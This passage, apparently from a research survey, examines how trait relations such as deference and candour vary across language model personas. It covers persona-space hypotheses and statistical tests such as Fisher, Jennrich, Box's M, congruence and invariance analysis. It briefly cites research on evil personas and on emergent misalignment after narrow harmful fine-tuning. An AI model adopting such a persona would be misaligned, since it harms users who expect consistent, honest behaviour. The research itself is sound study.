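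Personas with very different traits can also share mechanisms inside the network. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, trained a simple formula to predict the assistant's choices between tasks from the network's internal activity. The same formula predicted the choices of an evil persona with opposite preferences, so the two personas share a mechanism for representing preferences.

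### Persona space and its regions

In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) set out three hypotheses about how networks implement personas. They aim to decide which entity in a language model, if any, should count as a mind, but the hypotheses also have consequences for relations among traits.

The gateway hypothesis is that single directions in the network's internal activity shape behaviour in most contexts. Moving the activity along a direction for "evil", for example, changes the model's answers about politics, medicine and dinner guests. Beckmann and Butlin rely mainly on research in which narrow training had broad effects. They argue that a few thousand examples of insecure code couldn't have taught a model malicious answers about everything else, so the model must already have been capable of giving them.

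If a direction works the same way everywhere, its spillover onto other traits should be the same in every persona. Suppose moving one unit along the direction raises deference by 4 points and lowers candour by 3. The ratio of the change in candour to the change in deference is then −0.75 for both the courtier and the sergeant. The simulator view, by contrast, allows the sergeant to become more deferential without becoming less candid.

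The persona-space hypothesis is that a few such directions together specify the whole profile. If average trait levels depend linearly on position in this space, one can write

*t* = *b* + *Wx*

where *t* is the list of a persona's average trait levels, *x* is its position, *W* gives the effect of each coordinate on each trait, and *b* is a constant. The between-persona covariance matrix is then *W* Cov(*x*) *W*ᵀ. With four coordinates, at most four factors can account for the correlations among any number of traits, apart from measurement error. The evidence for a small number of coordinates comes mainly from Lu and colleagues' analysis of 275 roles in three models. The formula puts no limit on within-persona structure, which depends on how each persona responds to different situations.

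The third hypothesis is that the space contains stable regions, which a model tends to enter and then stay in. Beckmann and Butlin see partial evidence for three such regions: the assistant, an evil persona, and a persona that claims to be conscious, which they call Aura. They distinguish these personas from shallow roles. An assistant playing the *Harry Potter* villain Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, according to research they cite, but a model pushed further into the character doesn't. A role prompt may therefore leave the assistant's trait relations largely intact, while a change of region may replace many of them at once. Beckmann and Butlin accept that the simulator view might be vindicated if personas turn out to blend into one another with no boundaries.

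### The sceptical view

A sceptic would say that models have little trait structure to locate. They respond to surface features of the prompt, and an average over many responses looks like a trait only because the tester has named it. This view rests partly on results described earlier, such as Meyer and colleagues' finding that response bias accounts for most differences in models' personality scores. Marks and colleagues describe an example of such a bias. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it does, answered that the equation was incorrect, and then apologised and said that it was true. They suspect that the model has a strong habit of answering "no" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic. They think it was trying and failing to portray a consistent assistant, but a sceptic can reasonably reply that the habit explains the answer without any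 character.

A philosophical sceptic may also doubt that anything persists through a conversation to have traits. The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that the lasting conversational partner is an illusion, because only the transcript and the network's fixed weights connect one step of processing to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the network also draws on stored internal activity from earlier in the conversation. In one experiment, they took a conversation in which the model Qwen 3 32B had drifted into the Aura persona and altered this stored activity for the model's own past turns, leaving the text unchanged. When asked "who are you?", the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" in all ten replies before the change and a "language model" in all ten afterwards.

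This experiment is small, but it suggests that something besides the visible text carries the persona forward. Testers therefore have a practical reason to start each persona in a new conversation, since traces of the previous one could affect the results. The experiment doesn't answer the sceptic about trait relations, because a model can consistently describe itself in the same way without having stable correlations among its dispositions.

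### Predictions for each kind of relation

The table gives the simplest version of each account. None of the sources derives all of these predictions, and a defender could modify most of them.

| Account | Within-persona structure | Between-persona structure | Between-model structure | Spillover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator view | Changes to suit the character | Follows the human record, so it is similar in all well-trained models | Weak, because models differ mainly through errors of portrayal | Depends on the character |
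| Persona selection model | Set by training in the default persona, and suited to the character in others | Follows the human record, with some leakage from the assistant | Resembles between-persona structure when models are in their default personas | After training, matches the base model's between-persona structure |
| Network dispositions | Pulled in the same direction in every persona | Unchanged if the network adds the same amount to every persona | Persists when all the models change persona | Partly the same in every persona |
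| Persona space with regions | Similar within a region, with abrupt changes at its boundary | A few factors, with personas in clusters | Similar across personas only if the models have similar spaces | A fixed ratio for each direction, at least within a region |
| Sceptical view | Changes with wording and format | Changes with the measure | Mostly shared response biases | Doesn't carry over to other measures |

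### Why stability and change are both ambiguous

The simulator view predicts stable between-persona structure, so finding it is no evidence against the view. Stable within-persona structure would count against the view only if the personas included characters like the sergeant, for whom there is independent evidence that traits are related differently. If most people in the record are less candid when they are more deferential, a faithful simulator will reproduce that pattern in most personas, so twenty ordinary professions could easily have similar correlations.

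A change in structure between personas is no more decisive. Suppose the courtier's two traits have a within-persona correlation of −0.60, the sergeant's have a correlation of 0, and each trait has a variance of 100, so the covariances are −60 and 0. If the network adds a disposition of its own, unrelated to the characters' patterns, with a variance of 50 in each trait and a covariance of −40, the courtier's correlation becomes −100/150 ≈ −0.67 and the sergeant's −40/150 ≈ −0.27. The correlations still differ, although a good part of each comes from the network.

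A pure simulator can produce the same −0.27. Kang and colleagues point out that a short list of traits leaves most of a person unspecified, so separate runs of the same prompt can produce different people. Suppose the prompt says only "you are a sergeant", and the model portrays someone with the more usual correlation of −0.60 in 45% of replies and someone whose two traits are uncorrelated in the rest. If both kinds of speaker have the same averages and variances, the correlation across replies is 0.45 × −0.60 = −0.27. The tester would see a sergeant who was less candid when deferring and might attribute this to the network, when the cause was a vague prompt.

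### Results that would separate the accounts

A longer description would help to distinguish these two explanations. Kang and colleagues recommend using a detailed life story to make a model portray roughly one person. If the sergeant's correlation moves towards zero as the story gets longer, the vague prompt was responsible. If it stays near −0.27, the network or the assistant persona is probably contributing. The tester should choose characters whose trait relations are known from other evidence, such as human raters' scores for the character's behaviour in existing texts, because otherwise there is no way to tell what a faithful portrayal would look like.

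Researchers could then test the same personas on a base model and its post-trained version. A pull that appears only after post-training, like the preference in the coin-flip experiment, would suggest that the assistant's traits carry over to other characters. If the pull also appears in the base model, post-training can't be its source, but either the record or a limitation of the network could be.

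To tell whether a relation between traits comes from the training texts or from the network, researchers would have to change the texts. They could pretrain two small models on texts that differ only in how they describe one invented profession. In one version, its members would become more candid as they defer more, and in the other they would become less candid. If each model reproduced the relation in its own texts, that would strongly support the shared-data explanation. If both models showed the same relation despite the different texts, that would cast serious doubt on the explanation, at least for models of that size. Minder and colleagues' work shows that a persona can be added during pretraining, but nobody appears to have used the method to reverse a relation between traits.

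To test for stable regions, a tester could strengthen a persona in small steps, by adding to its description or by changing the network's activity directly, and measure the within-persona correlations among traits at each step. Long stretches of little change separated by sudden jumps would favour stable regions, especially if the model was hard to move back. Steady change would favour a smooth space. The test needs to use more than role prompts, because shallow roles might never move the model out of the assistant's region.

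All of these tests assume that there is a relation to explain, so the sceptic's objection has to be addressed first. The tester should measure each trait in at least two formats, such as choice tasks with balanced labels and free replies scored by a judge, and should also reword every persona. If deference and candour correlate in one format but not the other, there is little point in asking whether the correlation belongs to the character or to the network.

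## Statistical tests for whether trait relations stay the same

A tester can use several methods to check whether a relation between deference and candour found in one persona is the same in another. The tester can reach opposite conclusions from the same data, because some methods require every correlation to be equal and others require only that the correlations be similar. The four invented personas below show the differences. The tester scores each persona in 100 situations, and risk tolerance and deference each have a standard deviation of 10 in every persona.

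| | Persona A | Persona B | Persona C | Persona D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r*, risk tolerance and deference | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.50 |
| *r*, risk tolerance and candour | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.20 | +0.40 |
| *r*, deference and candour | −0.60 | +0.30 | −0.30 | −0.60 |
| Standard deviation of candour | 10 | 10 | 10 | 15 |

Compared with persona A, B reverses one correlation, C halves all three, and D keeps all three the same but varies more in candour. Most of the formulas below assume independent samples, so suppose for now that each persona gets its own 100 situations, drawn from the same pool.

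### One correlation in two personas

Strong correlations vary less from sample to sample than weak ones, which makes a raw difference between two correlations hard to judge. Ronald Fisher's transformation removes most of this problem:

*z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)]

The standard error of *z* is about 1/√(*n* − 3), where *n* is the number of situations, regardless of the true correlation. To compare two personas, the tester divides the difference between their *z* values by its standard error, √[1/(*n*₁ − 3) + 1/(*n*₂ − 3)].

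For deference and candour, *z* is −0.693 in persona A and +0.310 in persona B. The difference is 1.003 and its standard error is √(2/97) = 0.144, so the test statistic is about 7.0. If the true correlations were equal, the test statistic would exceed 1.96 in absolute value only 5% of the time.

Changes of sign this large are easy to detect, but smaller changes are expensive. Suppose the true correlation is 0.50 in one persona and 0.30 in the other, a difference of 0.2398 in *z*. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level, the tester needs

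*n* = 3 + 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)²/0.2398² ≈ 276

situations per persona. With 100 situations the chance is about 39%, and with the 50 situations of the crossed design described earlier it is about 21%.

Fisher's test also handles only one pair of traits at a time. Twenty-four traits form 276 pairs, so testing each at the 5% level would give about 14 false positives on average, even if the two personas had identical trait relations.

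A crossed design puts both personas in the same situations, which breaks the assumption of independent samples. The `r.test` function in the statistical language R includes tests for correlations that are not independent. Another solution is to bootstrap by redrawing the situations at random with replacement, keeping both personas' scores for each situation together, and recomputing the difference between their correlations a few thousand times. The standard deviation of those differences gives the standard error.

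### Whole matrices

Robert Jennrich published a test in 1970 that compares all the correlations at once. For two personas, the statistic is

*J* = ½ tr(*Z*²) − diag(*Z*)ᵀ (*I* + *R̄* ∘ *R̄*⁻¹)⁻¹ diag(*Z*)

with *Z* = √[*n*₁*n*₂/(*n*₁ + *n*₂)] *R̄*⁻¹(*R*₁ − *R*₂). Here *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the two correlation matrices and *R̄* is their average, weighted by sample size. The symbol ∘ means multiplying entry by entry, tr adds up the diagonal and diag lists it. The first term is the difference between the matrices relative to sampling error. The second is a correction for the traits' standard deviations, which the tester also had to estimate. If the true matrices are equal, *J* follows a chi-squared distribution with *k*(*k* − 1)/2 degrees of freedom for *k* traits.

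With three traits, *J* has 3 degrees of freedom and exceeds 7.8 only 5% of the time by chance. It is 64.8 for personas A and B and 9.4 for A and C, so the test rejects equality for both pairs. *J* alone doesn't show that one relation reversed in B while all three weakened in C. The manual for Stata's *mvtest correlations* gives a version for more than two groups. With twenty personas and three traits, this version has 57 degrees of freedom, and a significant result doesn't identify which personas differ.

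Testers should check that their software follows Jennrich's formula. The code in psych documentation's *R/cortest.jennrich.R* (2025), part of a popular R package, uses *ZZ*ᵀ instead of *Z*², and *R̄* ∘ *R̄* instead of *I* + *R̄* ∘ *R̄*⁻¹. For personas A and B, it gives a test statistic of about 80 instead of 64.8. Sattler and Pauly (2022), in *Testing Hypotheses about Correlation Matrices in General MANOVA Designs*, ran Jennrich's test from an earlier release of the same package on simulated data with equal correlations. The false-alarm rate moved further from 5% as the samples grew. For normally distributed data, in theory the rate should move closer to 5%, so the code may be at fault rather than the test.

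Non-normal scores are a problem even with correct code. For one family of heavy-tailed distributions, chance differences grow by a factor of 1 + *κ*, where *κ* measures how heavy the tails are (Kuketayev, 2026, *Connecting Riemannian Geometry and Statistical Inference for Correlation Matrices*). At *κ* = 0.5, the three-trait test would raise false alarms about 16% of the time instead of 5%. A judge's scores often pile up at 0 or 100, so testers can't assume they are normal. Sattler and Pauly's own test doesn't require normality. In their simulations with five variables, the best version had false-alarm rates between 4.8% and 5.4% once the two samples together contained at least 100 cases.

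George Box's *M* test is stricter, because it requires equal covariances and therefore equal variances too:

*M* = (*n*₁ + *n*₂ − 2) ln|*S*| − (*n*₁ − 1) ln|*S*₁| − (*n*₂ − 1) ln|*S*₂|

*S*₁ and *S*₂ are the two covariance matrices, *S* is their pooled version, and the bars denote determinants. After a small correction, *M* follows a chi-squared distribution with *k*(*k* + 1)/2 degrees of freedom. For personas A and D, *M* is about 20 on 6 degrees of freedom (*p* = 0.003), although all their correlations are identical. For A and C, *M* is 12.2, just short of the 12.6 needed to reject, because the test also compares variances, which haven't changed, and this reduces its power to detect a change in correlations. The test is very sensitive to departures from normality.

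Jennrich's test is appropriate for checking whether traits are related in the same way across personas. But a company that uses deference scores to predict candour scores, both in points, also needs to compare the covariances, because a one-point rise in deference goes with a 0.6-point fall in candour in persona A and a 0.9-point fall in persona D.

### Pattern and slope

A failed test of equality leaves open whether different pairs of traits are now the most strongly related, or whether the same relations are all stronger or weaker. Two numbers separate these. If *a* lists persona A's correlations and *b* lists another persona's,

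pattern = Σ*ab*/√(Σ*a*² Σ*b*²)  and  slope = Σ*ab*/Σ*a*²

Pattern is the cosine similarity of the two lists, and slope is the steepness of the best-fitting line through zero in a plot of *b* against *a*. Compared with A, persona C has a pattern of 1 and a slope of 0.5, so its relations rank in the same order but are all half as strong. Persona B has a pattern of 0.37 and a slope of 0.30. A slope below 1 may only reflect noisier scoring in one persona, since noise also weakens correlations.

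Ecologists and geneticists often compare matrices with Nathan Mantel's permutation test. For two correlation matrices, the test computes the correlation between their corresponding entries. It then shuffles the trait labels of one matrix many times and counts how often the shuffled correlation is at least as high as the original. Shuffling labels rather than single entries keeps each trait's correlations together, which matters because all the correlations involving deference, for example, depend on the same deference scores.

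A significant Mantel test is evidence only that two personas' trait relations are somewhat similar. Personas A and C have a Mantel correlation of 1 even though the relations in one are half as strong as in the other. The test is also useless for small batteries. Three traits, for example, have only six orderings, so *p* can never fall below 1/6.

The Mantel correlation can also change when a trait's scale is reversed, even if the direction of scoring is arbitrary. For personas A and B, it is +0.51. If the tester reverses the deference scale and calls it "independence", two correlations change sign in each persona and the Mantel correlation becomes −0.80, with no change in the data. This is because the Mantel calculation subtracts the average from each persona's list of correlations, and reversing a scale changes that average. The cosine doesn't subtract the average, so it stays at 0.37 and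 is the better measure of pattern for signed correlations.

### Similar factors

With dozens of traits, researchers usually compare factors instead of single correlations. Tucker's congruence coefficient for two factors with loadings *x* and *y* is

φ = Σ*xy*/√(Σ*x*² Σ*y*²)

φ is also a cosine, so it measures the pattern of the loadings but not the slope. If every loading in one persona is half its value in the other, φ is still 1.

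φ can be high even when an important relation has reversed. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the traits that captures the most variance. The weights for risk tolerance, deference and candour are 0.54, −0.61 and 0.58 in persona A, and 0.76, −0.60 and 0.24 in persona B. Their φ is 0.92, comfortably above the 0.85 that researchers conventionally read as fair similarity. Yet deference and candour correlate at −0.60 in one persona and +0.30 in the other. The clue is in the variance explained: the component covers 67% of it in A and 51% in B, where a second component covers another 43%. A tester who reported only the best-matching factor would miss the reversal.

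Lovik, Nassiri and colleagues (2020), in *A Modified Tucker’s Congruence Coefficient for Factor Matching*, review other weaknesses, including that φ is high almost automatically when loadings mostly share a sign. For one set of all-positive loadings they cite, no reordering could bring φ below 0.67. Researchers also have to work out which factors correspond before comparing them. When Lovik and colleagues factored 1,000 overlapping subsets of one personality survey, 449 of the analyses produced the factors in a different order from the first analysis.

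One proposed change to the congruence coefficient φ replaces each product *xy* with its absolute value, so that a reverse-scored item doesn't make two equivalent factors look different. This would be a mistake when comparing trait relations across personas, because it would hide the reversals the tester is looking for. If two traits load 0.7 and 0.7 on a factor in one persona and 0.7 and −0.7 in another, φ is 0 but the modified coefficient is 1.

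φ is easier to interpret when compared with its values for random data. Hunter and colleagues extracted three factors from each of three models and compared each model's factors with the consensus of the other two. Every φ was at least 0.92, while the 95th percentile for random data was 0.58, so chance is a poor explanation for the match. But each data point was a version of a model in which the researchers had raised or lowered some trait, so these factors describe how changing one trait affects others rather than how traits are related within a persona.

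Factors can also match perfectly while the correlations between them change, as happened with the Australian managers' neuroticism and conscientiousness. φ compares loadings only.

### Does the test measure the same trait in both personas?

All the methods so far assume that the scores measure the same traits in every persona. Suppose the tester measures deference partly by whether the model carries out orders without comment. In most personas this may reflect deference, but in a tight-lipped one it may mainly reflect a lack of candour. The measured correlation between deference and candour could then change even if the relation between the traits stayed the same.

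Measurement invariance rules this out. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, define it as the condition that the distribution of answers, given the trait, is the same in every group. Researchers usually check it with multi-group confirmatory factor analysis, in which they specify in advance which measures depend on which factors. For persona *g*, the model is

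*x* = *ν*_g + *Λ*_g *ξ* + *ε*  and so  Cov(*x*) = *Λ*_g *Φ*_g *Λ*_gᵀ + *Θ*_g

Here *x* lists the measures, *ξ* the traits behind them and *ε* the errors. *ν* holds the intercepts (the expected scores when the traits are at zero), *Λ* the loadings, *Φ* the covariances among the traits and *Θ* those among the errors. The researchers fit a series of models, each with more equality constraints than the last:

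- Configural invariance: the same measures depend on the same traits in every persona, but the sizes of the loadings can differ.
- Metric invariance: the loadings *Λ* are equal.
- Scalar invariance: the intercepts *ν* are equal as well.

Comparing relations among traits requires only metric invariance, whereas comparing average trait levels also requires scalar invariance. The weaker requirement is useful because personas often shift intercepts. But neither level of invariance shows that the relations are the same, since both allow the trait covariance matrix *Φ* to differ between personas. Testing for that requires constraining *Φ* to be equal, which *A study exploring predictors of cell phone use while walking among adolescents* lists as a separate step. A report of "full invariance" across personas may not include this test. Because *Φ* also contains variances, a tester interested only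 in correlations should constrain the correlations to be equal and leave the variances free.

Researchers use fit indices to judge how well each statistical model fits the data. The comparative fit index (CFI) and the similar Tucker–Lewis index measure how much better the model fits than one in which all the measures are unrelated, and 1 is the best score. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit per degree of freedom, and 0 is best. Sühr and colleagues use the common cut-offs of at least 0.95 for the first two indices and at most 0.06 for RMSEA. For each added constraint, *Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral Health Outcomes* allows CFI to fall by up to 0.010 and RMSEA to rise by up to 0.015, but notes that there is no consensus on these values.

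*In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) applied the procedure to men and women simulated by a language model. CFI was 0.954 for the configural model, 0.953 with equal loadings and 0.932 with equal intercepts. By the usual rule, metric invariance holds and scalar invariance doesn't. A stricter reader could also reject metric invariance, because requiring equal loadings raised chi-squared by 36.9 for 19 degrees of freedom. An increase at least that large would happen less than 1% of the time if the loadings were equal.

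The configural model, the starting point for these tests, was also doubtful. Its chi-squared was 1,114 on 520 degrees of freedom, so it clearly failed the test of exact fit, and its RMSEA was 0.083. In *Improving measurement-invariance assessments*, Hayduk (2016) criticises the general practice of continuing from a configural model that has failed this test. If the factors are wrong in both groups, equal loadings on them mean little. Sühr and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 answer a Big Five questionnaire as 100 personas each. The five-factor model's CFI never exceeded 0.58, so they concluded that a multi-group analysis would be pointless and did not run one.

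*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) objects to the whole approach because human data from different cultures often fail the same tests. This is a good argument against using fit to grade how human a model's personas are. It is a weaker argument against using the tests to compare two personas of one model, because testers can't interpret a changed correlation unless they know whether the measures work the same way in both. When the factor model fits badly, it is safer to analyse the observed scores and make claims only about them.

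### Distances between matrices

To compare twenty personas, a tester may want a single distance for each of the 190 pairs. The simplest is the square root of the sum of squared differences between corresponding correlations. This distance treats a change from 0.00 to 0.10 as equal to one from 0.89 to 0.99, although the second makes a much larger difference to how well one trait predicts the other.

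The affine-invariant distance avoids this. It relies on the fact that covariance matrices are normally positive-definite, which means that every weighted sum of the traits has a positive variance:

*d* = √(Σ ln² *λ*)

The *λ* are the eigenvalues of *R*₁⁻¹*R*₂, and each is the ratio between the two personas' variances for one weighted sum of the traits. For A and B they are 0.25, 1.00 and 3.29, so one weighted sum has a quarter as much variance in B as in A, and another has more than three times as much. The distance between A and B is 1.84, compared with 0.71 between A and C.

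This distance was designed for covariance matrices, and *Geodesics of the Quotient-Affine Metrics on Full-Rank Correlation Matrices* (2021) argues that such tools don't fit the geometry of correlation matrices. The quotient-affine distance instead takes the smallest affine-invariant distance over all possible rescalings of the traits. For two traits, it is √2 times the difference in Fisher's *z*. Kuketayev proved that for small differences it is equivalent to Jennrich's test. This equivalence also shows how much distance to expect from noise. With three traits and 100 situations per persona, the estimated correlation matrices of two personas with identical true correlations would typically be about 0.35 apart.

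The quotient-affine distance has no general formula, so computing it requires numerical optimisation. *Theoretically and computationally convenient geometries on full-rank correlation matrices* (2022) offers alternatives that are easier to compute. All of these distances require more situations than traits. With 24 traits and 20 situations, for example, some weighted sum of the traits has zero variance in the sample, so the distances are undefined.

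Distances are most useful for testing whether personas fall into regions, because a tester can look for clusters without deciding in advance which relations should change.

### A non-significant difference is not evidence of sameness

Suppose a tester measures the correlation between risk tolerance and deference at −0.50 in one persona and −0.42 in another, with 100 situations each. Fisher's statistic is 0.71 and *p* is 0.48, but the experiment is too small to show whether the relation is stable. The 90% confidence interval for the difference in *z* runs from −0.13 to 0.34, which includes differences larger than the one between correlations of 0.50 and 0.30. A tester who wanted to report stability could usually get a nonsignificant result by using few situations.

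Jiang, Mai and Yuan (2017), in *Advances in Measurement Invariance and Mean Comparison of Latent Variables*, warn that researchers routinely treat a series of non-significant tests as proof of invariance. They recommend equivalence testing instead. The tester first chooses the largest difference small enough to ignore, then concludes that the relations are practically the same only if the data rule out anything larger.

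For a single correlation, the tester checks whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the chosen margin. If the margin is 0.24 in *z*, the difference between correlations of 0.50 and 0.30, the interval above extends beyond it, and the tester can conclude neither that the correlations differ nor that they are the same. With 400 situations per persona and the same two correlations, the interval would run from −0.02 to 0.22, and the tester could claim equivalence. If the true correlations are identical, the tester needs about 301 situations per persona for an 80% chance of showing equivalence.

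Choosing the margin is a judgement that should depend on how the result will be used. For example, a company that uses deference to screen for evasive replies might ask how far the correlation between deference and evasiveness could move before the screen missed too many of them. Testers should set the margin before seeing the data, since almost any result counts as equivalent under a wide enough margin.

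### Why repeated runs don't add cases

Testers can easily collect more rows from a language model. Suppose a tester runs each of 100 situations five times, gets nearly the same scores every time, and enters all 500 rows as separate cases. If the measured correlations are 0.50 and 0.30, Fisher's statistic rises from 1.67 (*p* = 0.10) to 3.78 (*p* = 0.0002). But the repeated runs add almost no information, so there are still only 100 independent cases.

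The simplest remedy is to average the runs for each situation before computing correlations. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) used weights instead. Each of the 25 models answered 300 questionnaire items 30 times. Contreras split the runs into two halves of 15 and gave each run a weight of 1/15, so that every model counted once. The five factors matched across the halves with φ of at least 0.957, but both halves came from the same 25 models, so this mainly shows that each model answers consistently across runs. In a harder test that left out one developer's models at a time, most factors still matched well, but φ for the verbosity factor fell to 0.61 without OpenAI's four models. The factor model also fitted badly, with a CFI of 0.53 in its strict form, so a factor can replicate closely even when the factor model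 describes the data poorly.

Han and colleagues handled repeated measures with random intercepts for model, temperature and prompt. Random intercepts let each group have its own average, but not its own relation between traits. A test of whether the relation stays the same therefore also needs a term for how the slope of candour on deference differs between personas.

Sühr and colleagues found that, without personas, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the same answer to most questionnaire items on every run, at all three temperatures they tried. Scores that don't vary can't be correlated. Assigning personas made the scores vary, but the correlations then described differences between personas. Asking all the items in one conversation also links the answers, because each reply can influence the next.

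### Predicting behaviour in another persona

The most telling check is to fit the relations in one persona and use them to predict behaviour in another. In persona A, the best prediction of candour from the other two traits, all in standardised scores, is

candour = 0.13 × risk tolerance − 0.53 × deference

This formula accounts for 37% of the variance in candour in persona A. To test it in another persona, the tester standardises the scores with that persona's own averages and standard deviations, estimated from a separate set of situations, so that changed trait levels don't count as errors. The tester then applies the formula to situations that weren't used to fit it.

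In persona B, the formula's prediction errors have 1.59 times the variance of candour itself, so it does worse than guessing the average every time, even though φ for the first component was 0.92. In persona C, the pattern transferred but the slope did not. The predictions correlate with candour at 0.32, close to the 0.33 that a formula fitted in C would achieve, but they are too extreme and account for only 4% of the variance instead of the possible 11%.

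This check doesn't require normally distributed data or a correct factor model. Chance patterns in the first persona's data make the predictions worse, but they can look like real structure when factors are compared. A high φ can't replace this check, because patterns that look similar sometimes fail to transfer between assigned roles.

The score should be compared with the accuracy of two forecasts: one that uses relations fitted in the second persona itself, and one that uses no relations. Hunter and colleagues' results show why the second comparison matters. They forecast how fine-tuning a model to raise one trait would change its other traits. Forecasts based on the effects of system prompts in the same model had a rank correlation of 0.58 with the measured changes, but so did a forecast that ignored which trait the training targeted and used the average change across the other training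 runs. Only forecasts from the same kind of training on other models did clearly better, at 0.71.

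## Measurement errors that create or hide changes in structure

A formula that predicts candour from deference equally well in two personas may still reflect a habit of answering rather than a relation between the traits. For example, a model that tends to give high ratings will agree with statements about both deference and candour, so each score will help predict the other. If a persona strengthens or weakens this habit, the correlation between the scores will change even though the traits have not.

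### How much of a score is response bias

Meyer and colleagues separate the habit from the trait with a model of a single answer. For respondent *i* and item *j*,

*x*_ij = *m* + *k*_j(*θ*_i − *m*) + *b*_i + *ε*_ij

Here *m* is the midpoint of the scale, *θ* the trait level, *b* the response bias and *ε* noise. The sign *k* is +1 for a forward-keyed item, where agreement indicates more of the trait, and −1 for a reverse-keyed item, where agreement indicates less. On a five-point scale, a respondent with a trait level of 3.5 and a bias of +0.5 averages 4 on forward-keyed items and 3 on reverse-keyed ones.

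Leaving out noise, the two averages are *θ* + *b* and 2*m* − *θ* + *b*. The constant 2*m* doesn't affect the covariance across respondents, which is

Cov(*θ* + *b*, −*θ* + *b*) = Var(*b*) − Var(*θ*) + Cov(*θ*, *b*) − Cov(*b*, *θ*) = Var(*b*) − Var(*θ*)

The trait moves the two averages in opposite directions, while the bias moves them in the same direction. A positive correlation between them therefore means that respondents differ more in bias than in the trait. If trait and bias are independent, the share of the variance due to bias is (1 + *ρ*)/2, where *ρ* is that correlation.

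Meyer and colleagues applied this to a 300-item Big Five questionnaire. Among 20,993 people, *ρ* ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 across the five traits, so bias accounted for 9–16% of the differences between people. Among 56 models, *ρ* ranged from +0.61 to +0.81, so bias accounted for 81–90% of the differences. Without the five models that gave the same number for every item, *ρ* still ranged from +0.55 to +0.74. Among the 46 open models, larger ones were only slightly less biased. The correlation between the size of the bias and the logarithm of the parameter count was between −0.14 and −0.25, and it wasn't statistically significant for any trait. The ten proprietary models were less biased than the open ones but still more biased than the average person.

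Choice tasks had the same problem. Across 29 instruments for personality and risk preference, the models' answers became less consistent as the share of reverse-keyed items rose (*r* = −0.95, compared with −0.41 in people). On instruments with almost no reverse-keyed items, the average correlation between items was 0.61, which a tester would normally take as evidence of a coherent trait. On balanced instruments, the average was close to zero.

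These figures concern differences between models in their default personas. They don't show how much bias contributes to the variation between one model's personas or between situations within a persona.

### What a shared bias does to trait relations

The response model can be extended to relations between traits. What follows is a derivation, and Meyer and colleagues did not test it.

Suppose two unrelated traits each have a variance of 1, and the scores for both contain the same bias, with a variance of 4. If all the items are forward-keyed, the covariance of the scores is 4 and each score's variance is 1 + 4 = 5, so the scores correlate at 4/5 = 0.8. A persona that cuts the variance of the bias to 1 lowers the correlation to 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. A tester would report that the relation had weakened, although the traits are unrelated in both personas.

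Reverse-keyed items reduce the problem. After the scorer flips them, a scale with a proportion *p* of reverse-keyed items gives the score *θ* + (1 − 2*p*)*b*. The bias therefore adds (1 − 2*p*₁)(1 − 2*p*₂)Var(*b*) to the covariance of two scales. For two unrelated traits, this gives the following correlations:

| Reverse-keyed items in the two scales | Bias variance 4 | Bias variance 1 |
|---|---|---|
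| None in either | +0.80 | +0.50 |
| 30% in both | +0.39 | +0.14 |
| Half in both | 0 | 0 |
| None in one, all in the other | −0.80 | −0.50 |

Bias can also hide a real change. Suppose two traits, each with a variance of 1, correlate at −0.50 in one persona. Both are measured with forward-keyed scales, and the same bias, with a variance of 0.5, is added to both scores. The covariance of the scores is then −0.5 + 0.5 = 0. In a second persona, the traits are unrelated and there is no bias. The tester finds a correlation of zero in both personas and misses the difference.

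The bias distorts structure only if it affects both scores. It must also vary across situations to distort within-persona structure, or across personas to distort between-persona structure. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias was more consistent within a questionnaire than between questionnaires and choice tasks, so the risk of distortion is greatest when both scores come from the same questionnaire.

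Testers can remedy this by balancing the keying of both scales. Balancing only one removes the false covariance, but the bias still inflates the variance of the unbalanced scale's score and weakens any real correlation. If the questionnaire is unbalanced, the tester can average the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items separately, without rescoring the reverse-keyed ones. The response scale's midpoint plus half the difference between the averages (forward minus reverse) estimates the trait, and half their sum minus the midpoint estimates the bias. Testers should do this in every persona and report the variance of the bias alongside the correlations. Reversing the order of the answer options for every item isn't enough, because the pattern persisted when Meyer and colleagues tried it.

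Balanced keying doesn't remove a preference for extreme answers. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on harmful data chose extreme ratings more often when they answered in character. Suppose this preference multiplies each answer's distance from the midpoint by a factor that averages 1 and has a variance of 0.25. Two unrelated traits that both average one point above the midpoint, each with a variance of 0.25, would then correlate at +0.44. If a persona moves one of the averages to one point below the midpoint, the correlation becomes −0.44, so a change in trait level looks like a reversed relation. Asking the model to choose between two actions avoids this problem because it gives no ratings.

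### Self-descriptions that don't match behaviour

Even when a questionnaire is unbiased, a model's answers may not describe what it does. Contreras wrote items about behaviour specific to language models, such as unrequested disclaimers, so that a mismatch between answers and behaviour couldn't be blamed on questions designed for people. The five factors in the models' answers were responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness (caution and readiness to refuse) and verbosity. Contreras also collected 2,500 replies from the same 25 models to 20 ordinary prompts. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of the replies. Three judge models rated the full set, but each skipped replies from its own developer's models.

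The average correlation between self-reports and human ratings was 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Noise in the ratings doesn't explain the low correlation, since people and judges agreed with each other at 0.51. Guardedness was the trait that people rated most reliably, yet its correlation with self-reports was −0.14. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, while people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, but with only 25 models its confidence interval included zero.

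*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* reports a similar mismatch in how instruction tuning changes a model's values. When the researchers measured ten values through the text the models were likely to generate, tuning shifted them in much the same way in different models. But within each pair of base and tuned models, these shifts didn't match the shifts on a values questionnaire (average cosine −0.10). So a change in the correlations among questionnaire scores may be only a change in how the model describes itself.

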